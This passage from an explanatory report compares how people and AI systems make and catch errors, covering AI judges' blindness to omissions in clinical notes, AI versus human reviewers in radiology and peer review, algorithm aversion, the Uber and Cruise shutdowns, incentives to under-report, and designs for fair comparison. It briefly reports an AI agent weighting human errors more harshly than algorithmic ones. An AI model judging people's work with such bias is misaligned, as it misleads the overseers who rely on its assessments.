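AI reviewers are particularly bad at noticing what is missing. Litvak's test included seven errors that no system caught, and all seven were deletions. Litvak had removed the details of the study's advance registration from one paper, along with the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system pointed out that either was missing.

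*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by the team that audited the three AI scribes, measured this weakness in AI judges of clinical notes. The researchers made 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. In 298 pairs, they deleted a fact from the patient's consultation, such as a drug allergy. In the other 202, they added or altered something. An AI judge scored each note against the transcript, and the researchers calculated the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give 0.5.

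Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The task is harder in practice because a judge gets one note and has no intact copy to compare it with. Under those conditions, none of the eight flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than intact notes at a false-alarm rate that a clinic could tolerate.

These judges had to answer without reasoning first, which may have handicapped them. A Gemini model that was allowed a little reasoning still flagged far fewer of the notes with omissions (20%) than of those with added or altered content (91%). It flagged 2% of the intact notes.

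The researchers' explanation is that a false statement gives the judge specific text to check, while the question "is anything missing?" does not. To address this, they had the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and another caught 36.9% with a rate of 6.2%. Neither worked well when the note mentioned the deleted fact again elsewhere.

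Unlike LLM judges, physicians seem to catch omissions about as often as factual errors, although they miss many of both. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted factual errors and about the same share of the omissions. It also cites two studies with higher human detection rates. In one, clinicians who had the source document beside them caught about half of the omissions. In the other, twelve radiologists looking for missing words caught 62% on average, with individual results from 42% to 92%.

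These figures don't show whether people or AI judges catch more omissions, because the tasks were too different. The difference in pattern still matters when an AI judge compares human and AI notes, because the judge will favour whichever leaves more out.

### Human and AI reviewers on the same cases

Radiology has the most direct comparisons, because a radiologist's report is short and often contains errors that a reader can find without seeing the scan. The review article *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues planted common errors in 200 reports. OpenAI's GPT-4, now a very old model, caught about as many of them as radiologists did.

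Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, used naturally occurring errors rather than planted ones. Two senior radiologists at Chinese hospitals checked 95,582 real reports and found errors in 4.6% of them, although another senior radiologist had already routinely reviewed each report. The researchers then gave 300 of the faulty reports to three other radiologists and to Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

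The third comparison in the table comes from *PRISM* (2026), which measured what share of a pool of critical flaws in scientific papers each reviewer found.

| Study | Errors to find | Best or only AI reviewer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gertz and colleagues | Planted in 200 radiology reports | 82.7% | 80.0% to 89.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 335 natural errors in 300 radiology reports | 96% | 45% to 67% |
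| *PRISM* | Critical flaws in scientific papers | 64.4% | 31.1% |

The gap in Wang and colleagues' study is large, but the scoring probably widened it. Reviewers had to assign each error to the correct one of five categories, so a radiologist who spotted an error but put it in the wrong category was scored as having missed it. The errors were also all the kind that suits a language model, such as a typing mistake, "left knee" written for "right knee", or a conclusion that contradicts the description. The test did not cover findings on the scan that the report left out.

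Qwen3 caught 96% of the omissions among all the reports, but this doesn't necessarily contradict omission blindness, because an omission here meant that one part of a report lacked something another part contained. The model could read about a nodule in the description and look for it in the conclusion, much like checking a note against a list of facts.

All 300 reports contained an error, so the study did not compare false alarms. Across the full set, Qwen3 wrongly flagged about 1% or fewer of the correct reports, but errors were so rare that about one in ten of its alerts was false.

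Some of those false alerts may have been real errors that the two senior radiologists missed. Each would have needed nearly 1,500 hours to read all the reports at the speed of the fastest human readers in the test, about 56 seconds per report, so they probably read faster and less carefully.

The result from *PRISM* also calls for caution. Both percentages are probably too high, because a pool of known flaws leaves out any that every reviewer missed. The AI reviewer, Reviewer2, commented on everything it could find, whereas human reviewers tend to choose their points. At least 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 alleged did not exist.

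*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* judged quality instead of coverage. Its 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant, and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. For each paper, they also picked the best and worst of the journal's human reviewers:

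| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of its criticisms passed all three tests. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people could make as many as they liked and averaged about nine. The researchers regard the cap as a stricter bar for AI, but it could equally have helped, since a reviewer limited to five points will leave out the trivial ones. In total, the top-rated human reviewers made about twice as many criticisms that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2 did (544 ratings against 259).

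The overlap between reviews gives a rough idea of how much each reviewer misses. Another human reviewer made the same criticism as the first 25.8% of the time, and an AI reviewer did so 27.1% of the time. Not every difference is a miss, because editors choose reviewers with different expertise. Still, all three AI reviewers together failed to raise about 41% of the human criticisms that had passed all three tests. No human made about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and most of these were correct.

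Pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers matched 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs from two people, so a second AI reviewer is a poor independent check on the first.

No study seems to have directly compared whether people or AI catch more planted errors in scientific papers, omissions in clinical notes, or errors in AI-drafted messages to patients.

### How far planted errors resemble natural ones

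Researchers who plant errors know exactly what is wrong, but they also decide how hard the errors are to find. Litvak replaced his first set of errors with subtler ones because the first set was so basic that the AI models quickly reached the top of the scale. GPT-5.5's final score of 71 therefore depends partly on how subtle he made the errors. He also planted errors evenly across categories, and nobody knows how common each category is in real papers.

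A planted error may also matter less than intended. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists read reports with up to seven planted errors, without knowing how many each contained. The researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. The study is also one of the few to measure human false alarms. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, the radiologists recorded only three errors, none significant. They were less complete on reports with five to seven planted errors, where they recorded an average of 4.2.

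Realistic omissions are hard to create because clinical notes repeat information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports discarding 44% of attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

The team also tried its judges on real notes from the scribe audit, and both detection and false alarms rose sharply:

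| Method | Planted omissions caught | False alarms | Real notes with omissions flagged | Other real notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single combined instruction | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

A judge has more chances to flag a real note, which often lacks several facts, than a note with a planted error, which lacks only one. The last column probably overstates the false alarms, because the audit may have missed omissions in the notes it passed. But a clinic relying on the planted-error test would have expected a few false alarms per hundred notes and might have got dozens.

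Natural errors avoid this problem, but somebody has to find them first. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, collected 4,480 radiology reports with records of later changes. Such a collection records only errors that somebody noticed and corrected, so a reviewer's score on it is weak evidence about the errors that everybody overlooks.

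Litvak suggests estimating the natural mix of errors by dividing the number found in each category by the share of that category that reviewers usually catch. Like the correction for error logs, this fails when reviewers catch no errors in a category, as they caught none of Litvak's seven deletions.

Natural errors can also be harder to catch than planted ones, because the easy ones are gone by the time a reviewer sees the work. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models 90 code changes written by AI agents. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Across three effort levels for each model, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong changes and 9% of the correct ones. The best setting rejected 55% of the wrong ones. No people reviewed the same changes.

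The stricter standard was open to dispute. When Shen and colleagues rechecked the 90 labels, they revised 11. For 32 of the 55 wrong code changes, the test that the code failed may have required something that was not in the original request, so some of the recorded misses may have been reasonable decisions.

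## How does unequal recording affect whom organisations check and deploy?

An organisation may use the same error log to choose between people and AI and to decide whose work to check. Over 10,000 tasks each, the workers in the earlier example of an invented firm would produce these totals:

| Worker | True errors | Recorded | Unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| AI system, closely watched | 600 | 570 | 30 |
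| Worse AI system, errors hard to spot | 1,600 | 480 | 1,120 |

A manager who relies on the log will choose people over the closely watched AI system, because the log lists 500 errors for people and 570 for the AI system. That choice results in 400 more errors. If the firm fixes every error it records, 470 more errors get through with people than with the AI system, provided the firm would keep watching the AI system that closely.

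Suppose instead that the firm uses both AI and people, and has 1,000 extra checks to assign. If it divides them in proportion to logged errors, 533 go to AI work and 467 to human work. A reviewer who picks at random from the work with no recorded error, and catches every error in what they check, will find about 2 AI errors and 25 human ones. If all 1,000 checks went to human work, the reviewer would find about 53 errors.

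An uneven division of checks can also produce error records that seem to justify it. If an AI system and a human worker are equally accurate and the AI system gets 80% of the checks, about 80% of the errors found will be the AI system's. A firm that divides the next quarter's checks in proportion to those recorded errors will then give the AI system about 80% again.

Unrecorded AI errors cause the opposite problem. The worse AI system has fewer recorded errors than people, so the manager deploys it, and the firm gets 600 more errors than before. If the firm used both people and the AI system and divided its checks in proportion to recorded errors, the AI system would get just under half of the checks despite making 69% of the unrecorded errors. The firm may also check the AI system less because of its good record. If that halves the detection probability from 30% to 15%, the recorded error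 rate falls from 4.8% to 2.4%, which looks like an improvement.

A firm may never find out that it rejected a good AI system, because the system does no further work for the firm that could show the decision was wrong. The firm is more likely to learn that it deployed a bad one, because customers or auditors may eventually find the errors, though they may have done harm by then.

All this assumes that managers act on the log. The evidence for this assumption comes mostly from experiments on how individuals choose between people and algorithms. None of these experiments examined whether a distorted log changed a real organisation's deployment decisions, so that effect is inferred.

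### Choosing after seeing mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people bet on either a human forecaster or a statistical model. The forecasts were about how well business students had done or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. The human forecaster was usually the participant. Before choosing, participants saw how accurate the model had been, how accurate the human had been, both or neither. The model was more accurate in every experiment. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's for students and 90% to 97% more for states.

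Participants who saw only the model's results had, in effect, a complete error log for the model and none for the human. They were less likely to bet on the model than participants who had seen neither set of results. Seeing only the human's results did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on the human.

Participants who saw both records were still among the least likely to choose the model, although 610 of the 741 saw it do better. In one of the four experiments that compared the groups, the difference was not statistically significant when Dietvorst and colleagues counted only people who had seen the model do better (p = 0.11). They repeated that experiment with 1,036 participants and found a clear difference (p = 0.002).

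Later studies by other researchers have had mixed results. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller gave 87 people advice on forecasting river levels and attributed it to either an algorithm or a human expert. The first piece of advice was badly wrong and the rest was good. Participants did not reduce their use of the advice significantly more after the algorithm's mistake than after the expert's, and their use of the algorithm's advice later recovered more. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a moderate immediate effect.

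Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suggest that such conflicts arise because some studies measure how far people move towards advice, while others make them choose between forecasters. When Harvey and De Baets asked for a choice in a task of predicting the next value in a series, people's preference again shifted towards human forecasts after they saw the outcomes. Deploying a worker is also a choice, so the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues are probably the better guide to deployment.

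Harvey and De Baets also found that showing people the accuracy of both kinds of forecast could eliminate the effect. This remedy depends on accurate figures, so a manager in the invented firm who saw only the recorded error rates would still make the wrong choice.

A good record may also help an AI system less than it helps a person. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of results, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. Higher past success raised people's expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human.

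The admissions experiment by Tariq and colleagues more closely resembles unequal recording. Each participant read about a poor test result for either an admissions officer or an algorithm, and saw no result for the other. When asked which method the state should use in future, 441 of the 594 participants (74%) chose the one whose result they had not seen. When human officers were the usual method, 55% of those who read about the officer's failure still recommended officers, but only 11% of those who read about the algorithm's failure still recommended algorithms. When algorithms were the usual method, the figures were 18% and 19%.

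The participants had no evidence that the alternative was any better than the method that had done badly in a test. Avoiding that method may still be sensible, and the case was hypothetical. Similarly, a firm that tests its AI system but never its staff could reject the system after a bad result without knowing whether the staff do better.

Two large reviews suggest that people's general dislike of AI is weaker and more variable than these experiments imply. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. It found that people prefer AI only when they think it more capable than a person and see no need for personal treatment, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). With eight outliers excluded, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations under those conditions and preferred humans by 0.36 to 0.47 otherwise.

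Entering invoices hardly needs personal treatment, so a manager choosing between AI and a person would probably pick whichever seems more capable. An error log that overstates AI errors could lead a manager who would otherwise prefer AI to choose a person, though the review did not test this.

The other review, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades and found an average preference against AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The preference had almost disappeared in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic studies. Both reviews cover reactions to AI in general, so they don't settle whether seeing an AI system make mistakes still puts people off.

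Organisations may also let an AI system decide whose work to trust, but it may not read the log impartially. In Feng's experiment (*Human aversion?*, 2025), an AI agent gave human predictions too little weight and penalised human errors more than algorithmic ones. But *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that when several older models were asked to rate their trust, all rated human experts above algorithms.

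### Should AI have to meet a stricter standard?

A hospital in Copenhagen introduced an AI system to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and it got the first patient wrong. The team had spent almost a year planning the introduction and was surprised by its own scepticism after the error. For *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023), Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues then asked staff in the radiology department what error rates would be acceptable for people and for AI on these X-rays. The 44 who answered accepted an average of 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

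This was an informal poll at a morning meeting, open to secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists. The researchers excluded one person who would have accepted errors in 30% of human reports and 80% of AI reports. Including that person would narrow the gap between the error rates accepted for humans and for AI from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

In earlier tests against expert readings, the AI system had an error rate of 13%, and human readers had rates of 10% to 14%. If the department had enforced the limits from its poll, it would have rejected the AI system and might have kept people who were no more accurate.

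Specialist doctors have also wanted AI to do better than people. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) covered 632 eye, skin and radiology specialists and trainees in Australia and New Zealand in 2019. 64.1% thought AI should have to outperform the average specialist when screening for disease, and 80.1% thought it should when helping with diagnosis. Only between 5% and 20% of each specialist college's members responded, so the results may not represent the professions well.

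One argument for holding AI systems to a stricter standard than people is that an AI system can repeat the same error on a very large scale. If many wrong payments in one morning do more harm than the same number spread over a year, the AI system should have to make fewer errors than people. However, a firm that notices one of these repeated errors can also find and correct the rest together.

Another argument is that a colleague can learn from a mistake. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that American regulators usually approve medical AI in a "locked" form, which gives the same answer for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. The hospital therefore knows that an error will recur until the manufacturer releases a better version.

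Responsibility for AI errors may also be unclear. Liability for machine error was among the greatest concerns of the specialists Scheetz and colleagues surveyed. A hospital that doesn't know who would pay for a tumour missed by AI has reason to want fewer misses from AI than from its doctors, although the harm to the patient is the same in either case.

Holding AI to a stricter standard also has drawbacks. Lenskjold and colleagues expect a shortage of radiologists and suggest that a slightly less accurate AI system might be worth using for simple, low-risk X-rays if it freed radiologists for harder work. They conclude that AI doesn't necessarily need a lower error rate than people. That seems right when an error would do little harm and a long wait would be more harmful.

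Whatever standard a firm chooses, it should use estimates of the true error rates. Suppose the invented firm allows its AI system 60% as many errors as people, which is about the ratio in the Copenhagen poll. If the true error rates are 6% for the AI system and 10% for people, the AI system just passes. In the log, its error rate is 5.7% and the limit is 3.0%, so it fails badly. The firm meant to hold the AI system to a stricter standard, but it has also penalised it unintentionally, because the log captures a larger share of the AI system's errors than of people's.

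### The Uber and Cruise shutdowns

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. The investigation found serious faults in both the car and the company, although the suspension can look like a reaction to one highly visible error.

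*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains what went wrong. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response for a second, as designed. Even then it did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to when braking could no longer prevent a crash.

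Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo, the manufacturer, simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided the crash in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's crash log gave little warning of this flaw. The company's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves over the previous 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber, so a manager could easily have concluded that other drivers were the main problem. Safety operators, who sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The operators may have prevented earlier crashes by stepping in, which would have kept the flaw out of the log.

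The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award. But investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed the in-car camera footage of her.

Uber said it spot-checked this footage infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in under a year, but it kept records only of checks that found a violation. It could not say how many checks it had made, so nobody could calculate how often operators used their phones. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It said that a new tablet had simplified the second person's task and that having one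 operator per car let it run more cars. There is no evidence that clean disciplinary records influenced this decision, but such records could not have shown that one operator was enough.

One death is too little evidence to estimate a death rate, but it revealed a design flaw that Uber's other test cars presumably shared. Stopping the tests was therefore reasonable even without a comparison with human drivers. Uber resumed testing in December 2018, after changing the software and how it supervised operators. At first it tested only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

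Cruise's shutdown also followed a single crash. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

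The company's dishonesty was a separate reason to stop the cars, because a regulator that cannot trust the crash reports cannot estimate the true crash rate. The commercial decision to end the business came over a year later and had causes besides the crash, including cost and competition.

All the cars in a robotaxi fleet have, in effect, the same driver, so stopping the fleet after one car kills someone is similar to what a court may do when it takes a human driver off the road. It is not necessarily a double standard, even though no city bans human driving after a fatal crash. Long shutdowns are harder to justify for systems that are safer than people, as Waymo's appear to be, because the human drivers who replaced them would probably cause more crashes. Neither Uber nor Cruise had shown that its cars were safer than human drivers when it stopped running them.

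### The penalty for recording more

Organisations that are judged by their recorded errors have a reason to look less carefully for errors. Suppose two hospitals each have 10 infections per 100 operations. One phones every patient a month later and finds nine, while the other counts only infections that appear before the patient goes home and finds five. The second hospital will look better to anyone who compares their recorded infections. If payments also depend on the figures, the first hospital loses money because it found more of its infections.

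*Beyond the operating room* (Malheiro, Peleteiro and Correia, 2021) reviewed 16 studies of bowel surgery and found recorded infection rates from 3.2% to 27.6%. Some studies counted only infections recorded in hospital, while others followed patients for 30 days. But differences in follow-up can't explain the whole range, because the study with the lowest rate followed patients for 30 days, while an Australian study that counted only infections recorded in hospital had a rate of 9.6%. Patients, operations and definitions also differed.

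Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In data from ten infection-monitoring networks, the risk of a recorded infection was 8% lower in the second year of monitoring, and 14% lower in the eighth, than in the first. Malheiro and colleagues suggest that monitoring leads to better results, perhaps because hospitals act on what they find. The recorded risk would also fall if hospitals had learned to leave out doubtful cases. In a Swiss network, recorded infections became more common as monitoring continued, which could mean worse care or better detection.

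Independent audits can help distinguish between the two explanations. In New York State, where hospitals must monitor infections after colon surgery, trained staff audited the monitoring programme's data. A hospital gains less from not looking for infections if auditors reread patients' records and find the ones it left out.

The clot scans described earlier are evidence that thorough searching can make a hospital look worse. It is plausible that hospitals deliberately search less to protect their figures, but neither the scans nor the infection studies show that they do.

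AI developers may face a similar incentive. Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts led to embarrassing headlines, and a developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. There is no evidence here that any developer has searched less for this reason. Cruise's experience also shows that withholding information can harm a company if a regulator finds out. Customers could reduce the incentive by asking how much work a developer checked as well as how many errors it found.

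Employees also have a reason to under-report if their employer uses the log to decide whether AI should replace them. Suppose people in the invented firm stop reporting some of their mistakes, and the share recorded falls from 50% to 40%. Their recorded error rate drops from 5% to 4%. The AI system, which had seemed to make 14% more errors than people, now seems to make over 40% more, although the actual error rates haven't changed.

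## How can people and AI be compared fairly, as workers and as reviewers?

A firm with an incomplete error log can correct the log, or it can set up a new comparison in which AI and human errors are equally likely to come to light. Correcting the log is cheap but depends on assumptions about errors that nobody saw. A new comparison takes time and money, and it can still go wrong. These are the main designs, roughly from strongest to weakest:

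| Design | What it fixes | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, then an outcome that reveals errors | Unequal difficulty and unequal checking | Many tasks and a long wait | The outcome is missing for some decisions |
| Both do the same cases, with blinded review | Unequal difficulty and reviewers' prejudice | Doing the work twice | Reviewers recognise the AI's style or share people's mistakes |
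| Equal random audits | Unequal choice of what to check | Skilled auditors' time | Auditors soften their findings, or errors are too rare to turn up |
| Planted errors | Unknown detection probabilities | Preparing the errors and removing them afterwards | Planted errors are easier or harder to find than real ones |
| Corrected records with stated ranges | Part of the gap in recording | Very little | The range is too wide, or an assumption is wrong |

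The order is only a guide, since a careful audit is better than a trial with an unreliable outcome.

### Random assignment

In a randomised comparison, the firm assigns each task at random to a person or the AI system, so over enough tasks both get about equally difficult work. The firm then waits for an outcome that shows whether the work was right, as the Swedish mammography trial did with interval cancers.

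The outcome must be equally likely to reveal either worker's errors. The invoice firm could count complaints from suppliers, but an underpaid supplier is much more likely to complain than an overpaid one. If the clerk tends to underpay and the AI system tends to overpay, the complaints will make the AI system look better than it is.

The firm should also attribute each task to whoever received it first. If the AI system hands difficult invoices to the clerk and the firm counts them as hers, its results will cover only the easier invoices, which defeats most of the purpose of assigning invoices at random.

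### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Sometimes a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A lender only finds out whether an applicant would repay if it makes the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and described it in bail decisions, where a court only learns whether a defendant would return if a judge releases them.

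In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering the problem as a student, while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. The company had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved, so he could check the software where it was stricter than the officers but not where it was more lenient.

Suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applications, and 60 of the borrowers (10%) default. An AI system would have refused 50 of those 600, including 20 of the defaulters, and approved 100 applicants whom the officers refused. On the 550 loans that both would approve, the default rate is 7.3%, which makes the AI system look better. But its default rate on all 650 loans it would approve could be anywhere from 6.2%, if all 100 applicants the officers refused would have repaid, to 21.5%, if none would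 have.

The simplest remedy is to lend to some of those 100 applicants, chosen at random, and see whether they repay. A lender may be able to afford that, but a court can hardly experiment by releasing people it considers dangerous.

Lakkaraju and colleagues instead used differences between judges, in a method called contraction, which *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes as a heuristic. Researchers start with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, because their outcomes are known. They use the algorithm to select the riskiest of these for detention until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. They then compare how many of the people each would have released went on to fail. By this measure, algorithms did better than some judges. The method requires that judges get similar defendants, and it can't test an algorithm's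 decision to release someone whom even the lenient judges detained.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment at first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. At these hearings, a judge either requires an arrested person to deposit money (cash bail) or releases them without a deposit. In a randomly chosen subset of hearings, the judge also saw a recommendation calculated from the person's age and criminal record, but still made the decision.

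Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have behaved well without it. But the hearings were split into two groups at random, so each group should include about the same share of people who would have. If the judge released fewer of these people without bail in one group, more of them must have been given bail unnecessarily. The unknown share cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

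The formula is harder to evaluate on its own because it never made the decisions. In 89 of the 943 hearings without advice, the judge required cash bail and the formula would not have, so the relevant outcome is unknown. In another 195, the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended cash bail, so the outcome is known. Suppose that requiring cash bail unnecessarily and releasing someone who then commits a violent crime count as equal mistakes. If fewer than about 27% of those 195 people committed a violent crime after release, the formula would have made more mistakes about violent crime than the judge, even if it was right in all 89 of the other cases.

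Ben-Michael and colleagues' full analysis found that the formula alone was significantly less accurate than the judge on both missed court dates and new violent crime. A language model also did worse, but it was tested for a 2024 paper and is now very old. The comparison was informative partly because the formula was usually stricter than the judge. D'Amour explains that the range of possible results widens as an algorithm approves more of the cases that people refused.

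### The same cases, done twice

If no later outcome will reveal the errors, a person and the AI system can do the same cases, and reviewers can mark the results without knowing who produced them. Suppose that people and an AI system each complete the same 1,000 tasks:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 880 | 20 |
| **Person wrong** | 60 | 40 |

The error rates are 10% for people and 6% for the AI system, as in the earlier example. On 920 tasks, both were right or both were wrong, so the comparison depends on the other 80. The AI system was right on 60 of them and the person on 20. McNemar's test, the usual method for paired results like these, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two were equally accurate.

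Giving the person and the AI the same tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between error rates of 10% and 6%, a firm needs about 720 separate tasks for each worker. If both do the same tasks and their errors overlap as much as in the table, the firm needs only about 390 shared tasks. If the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, it needs about 720 shared tasks. Rare errors require much larger samples. For error rates of 1% and 0.6%, the firm needs about 7,800 separate tasks for each worker.

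Reviewers may recognise an AI system by its style. The firm can put all the work into one template, randomise the order of the two versions for each case, and ask reviewers afterwards to guess which version was the AI's. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. Reviewers may also share the workers' misconceptions and so overlook some of the 40 tasks that both got wrong.

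### The audit of American food assistance

In a random audit, people and AI work as usual. The firm randomly selects the same share of the tasks completed by each, and the same auditors check all of the selected work equally thoroughly. Neither then looks worse merely because a suspicious manager checked that work more closely.

One of the largest audits of human decisions covers the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor American households buy food. State caseworkers decide which households qualify and how much they receive. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Fact Sheet* (2018), states randomly select about 50,000 households a year for review, and federal staff re-review about 25,000 of those cases.

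*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explains that the state's auditors re-examine each file, interview the household again and collect new information. The interview matters because some errors can't be found from the file. An auditor can find a mistyped wage by comparing the entry with the payslip, but a job that the applicant never mentioned isn't in the documents. Chohlas-Wood assumes in the simulation that an AI reviewer working from the file would miss such a job. A state that replaced the interviews with this kind of AI review could therefore record fewer errors without paying benefits more accurately.

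The national payment error rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to USDA (2026). This is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits, not the share of cases with an error. Small errors don't count, and the threshold rose from $25 to $50 in 2012, fell to $37 in 2014 and reached $56 by 2024. The rate also includes errors that recipients caused, historically about a third of the total. A fair comparison of caseworkers with an AI system would have to exclude those errors and apply one threshold to both.

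Random selection of cases did not stop states from understating their SNAP payment error rates. Between 2004 and 2015, the federal government paid states over $220 million in bonuses for accurate payments and charged them almost $27 million in penalties. The USDA Office of Inspector General visited eight states for an audit published in 2015. In all eight, private consultants or state committees had found ways to reduce or remove errors identified by the states' own reviewers, instead of reporting them. The agency that runs SNAP disputed parts of the audit and objected that the inspectors had examined only 140 cases, though they had chosen them at random.

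The official SNAP error rate for 2014 was 3.66%. According to Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA*, eight states reported rates of 1.16% or lower that year, and a later federal review found problems in all eight. USDA suspended the national rate for 2015 and 2016 while it investigated, and found data problems in 42 states. The 2017 rate, the first under the improved process, was 6.3%. Caseworkers may have become less accurate in those three years, but better recording probably explains much of the rise, and USDA called the new figure more accurate.

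The inspector general recommended that the federal agency consider reviewing cases itself or hiring a third party, so that states would no longer report on their own errors. By the same reasoning, neither an AI system's vendor nor the staff the system might replace should make a firm's final decision about which errors count.

The SNAP audit also shows why a firm should check refusals. Federal regulations (eCFR) require states to sample both active cases and "negative" cases, in which they refused or ended benefits. The payment error rate depends on the active cases. According to Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates Initial Observations from Modeling Public QC Data* (2026), states pay no penalty for wrongly refusing or ending benefits. But a payment error rate of 6% or more could cost a state between 5% and 15% of its benefit spending, in most cases from October 2027. A state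 could therefore save money by turning away doubtful applicants, including some who are eligible.

Even this audit gives imprecise results for a single state. Its 50,000 reviews average about 940 per state or territory. If the error rate were a simple share of cases, a state with a true rate of 6% could easily record anything from 4.5% to 7.5%. A firm that audits 100 tasks per worker should expect much less precision.

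### Planted errors and corrected records

A firm that can't afford a large audit can plant errors in the work to estimate how likely its checks are to catch human and AI errors. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes each makes, such as swapped digits in the clerk's invoices and misread dates in the AI system's. Estimates from small tests are imprecise. If the checks catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the detection probability could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Real errors may also be easier or harder to find than planted ones, as the tests of AI reviewers showed.

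Correcting existing records costs least but depends most on assumptions. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), a group from universities, insurers, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Waymo and Cruise, give advice on doing this for automated cars in *RAVE Checklist* (RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). They call differences in crash reporting one of the biggest challenges in comparing automated cars with people. Their remedies include counting only crashes that are hard to miss and adjusting the human figures for unreported crashes, both described earlier. One study they cite used low, medium and high estimates of under-reporting to show how much the result depended on the adjustment.

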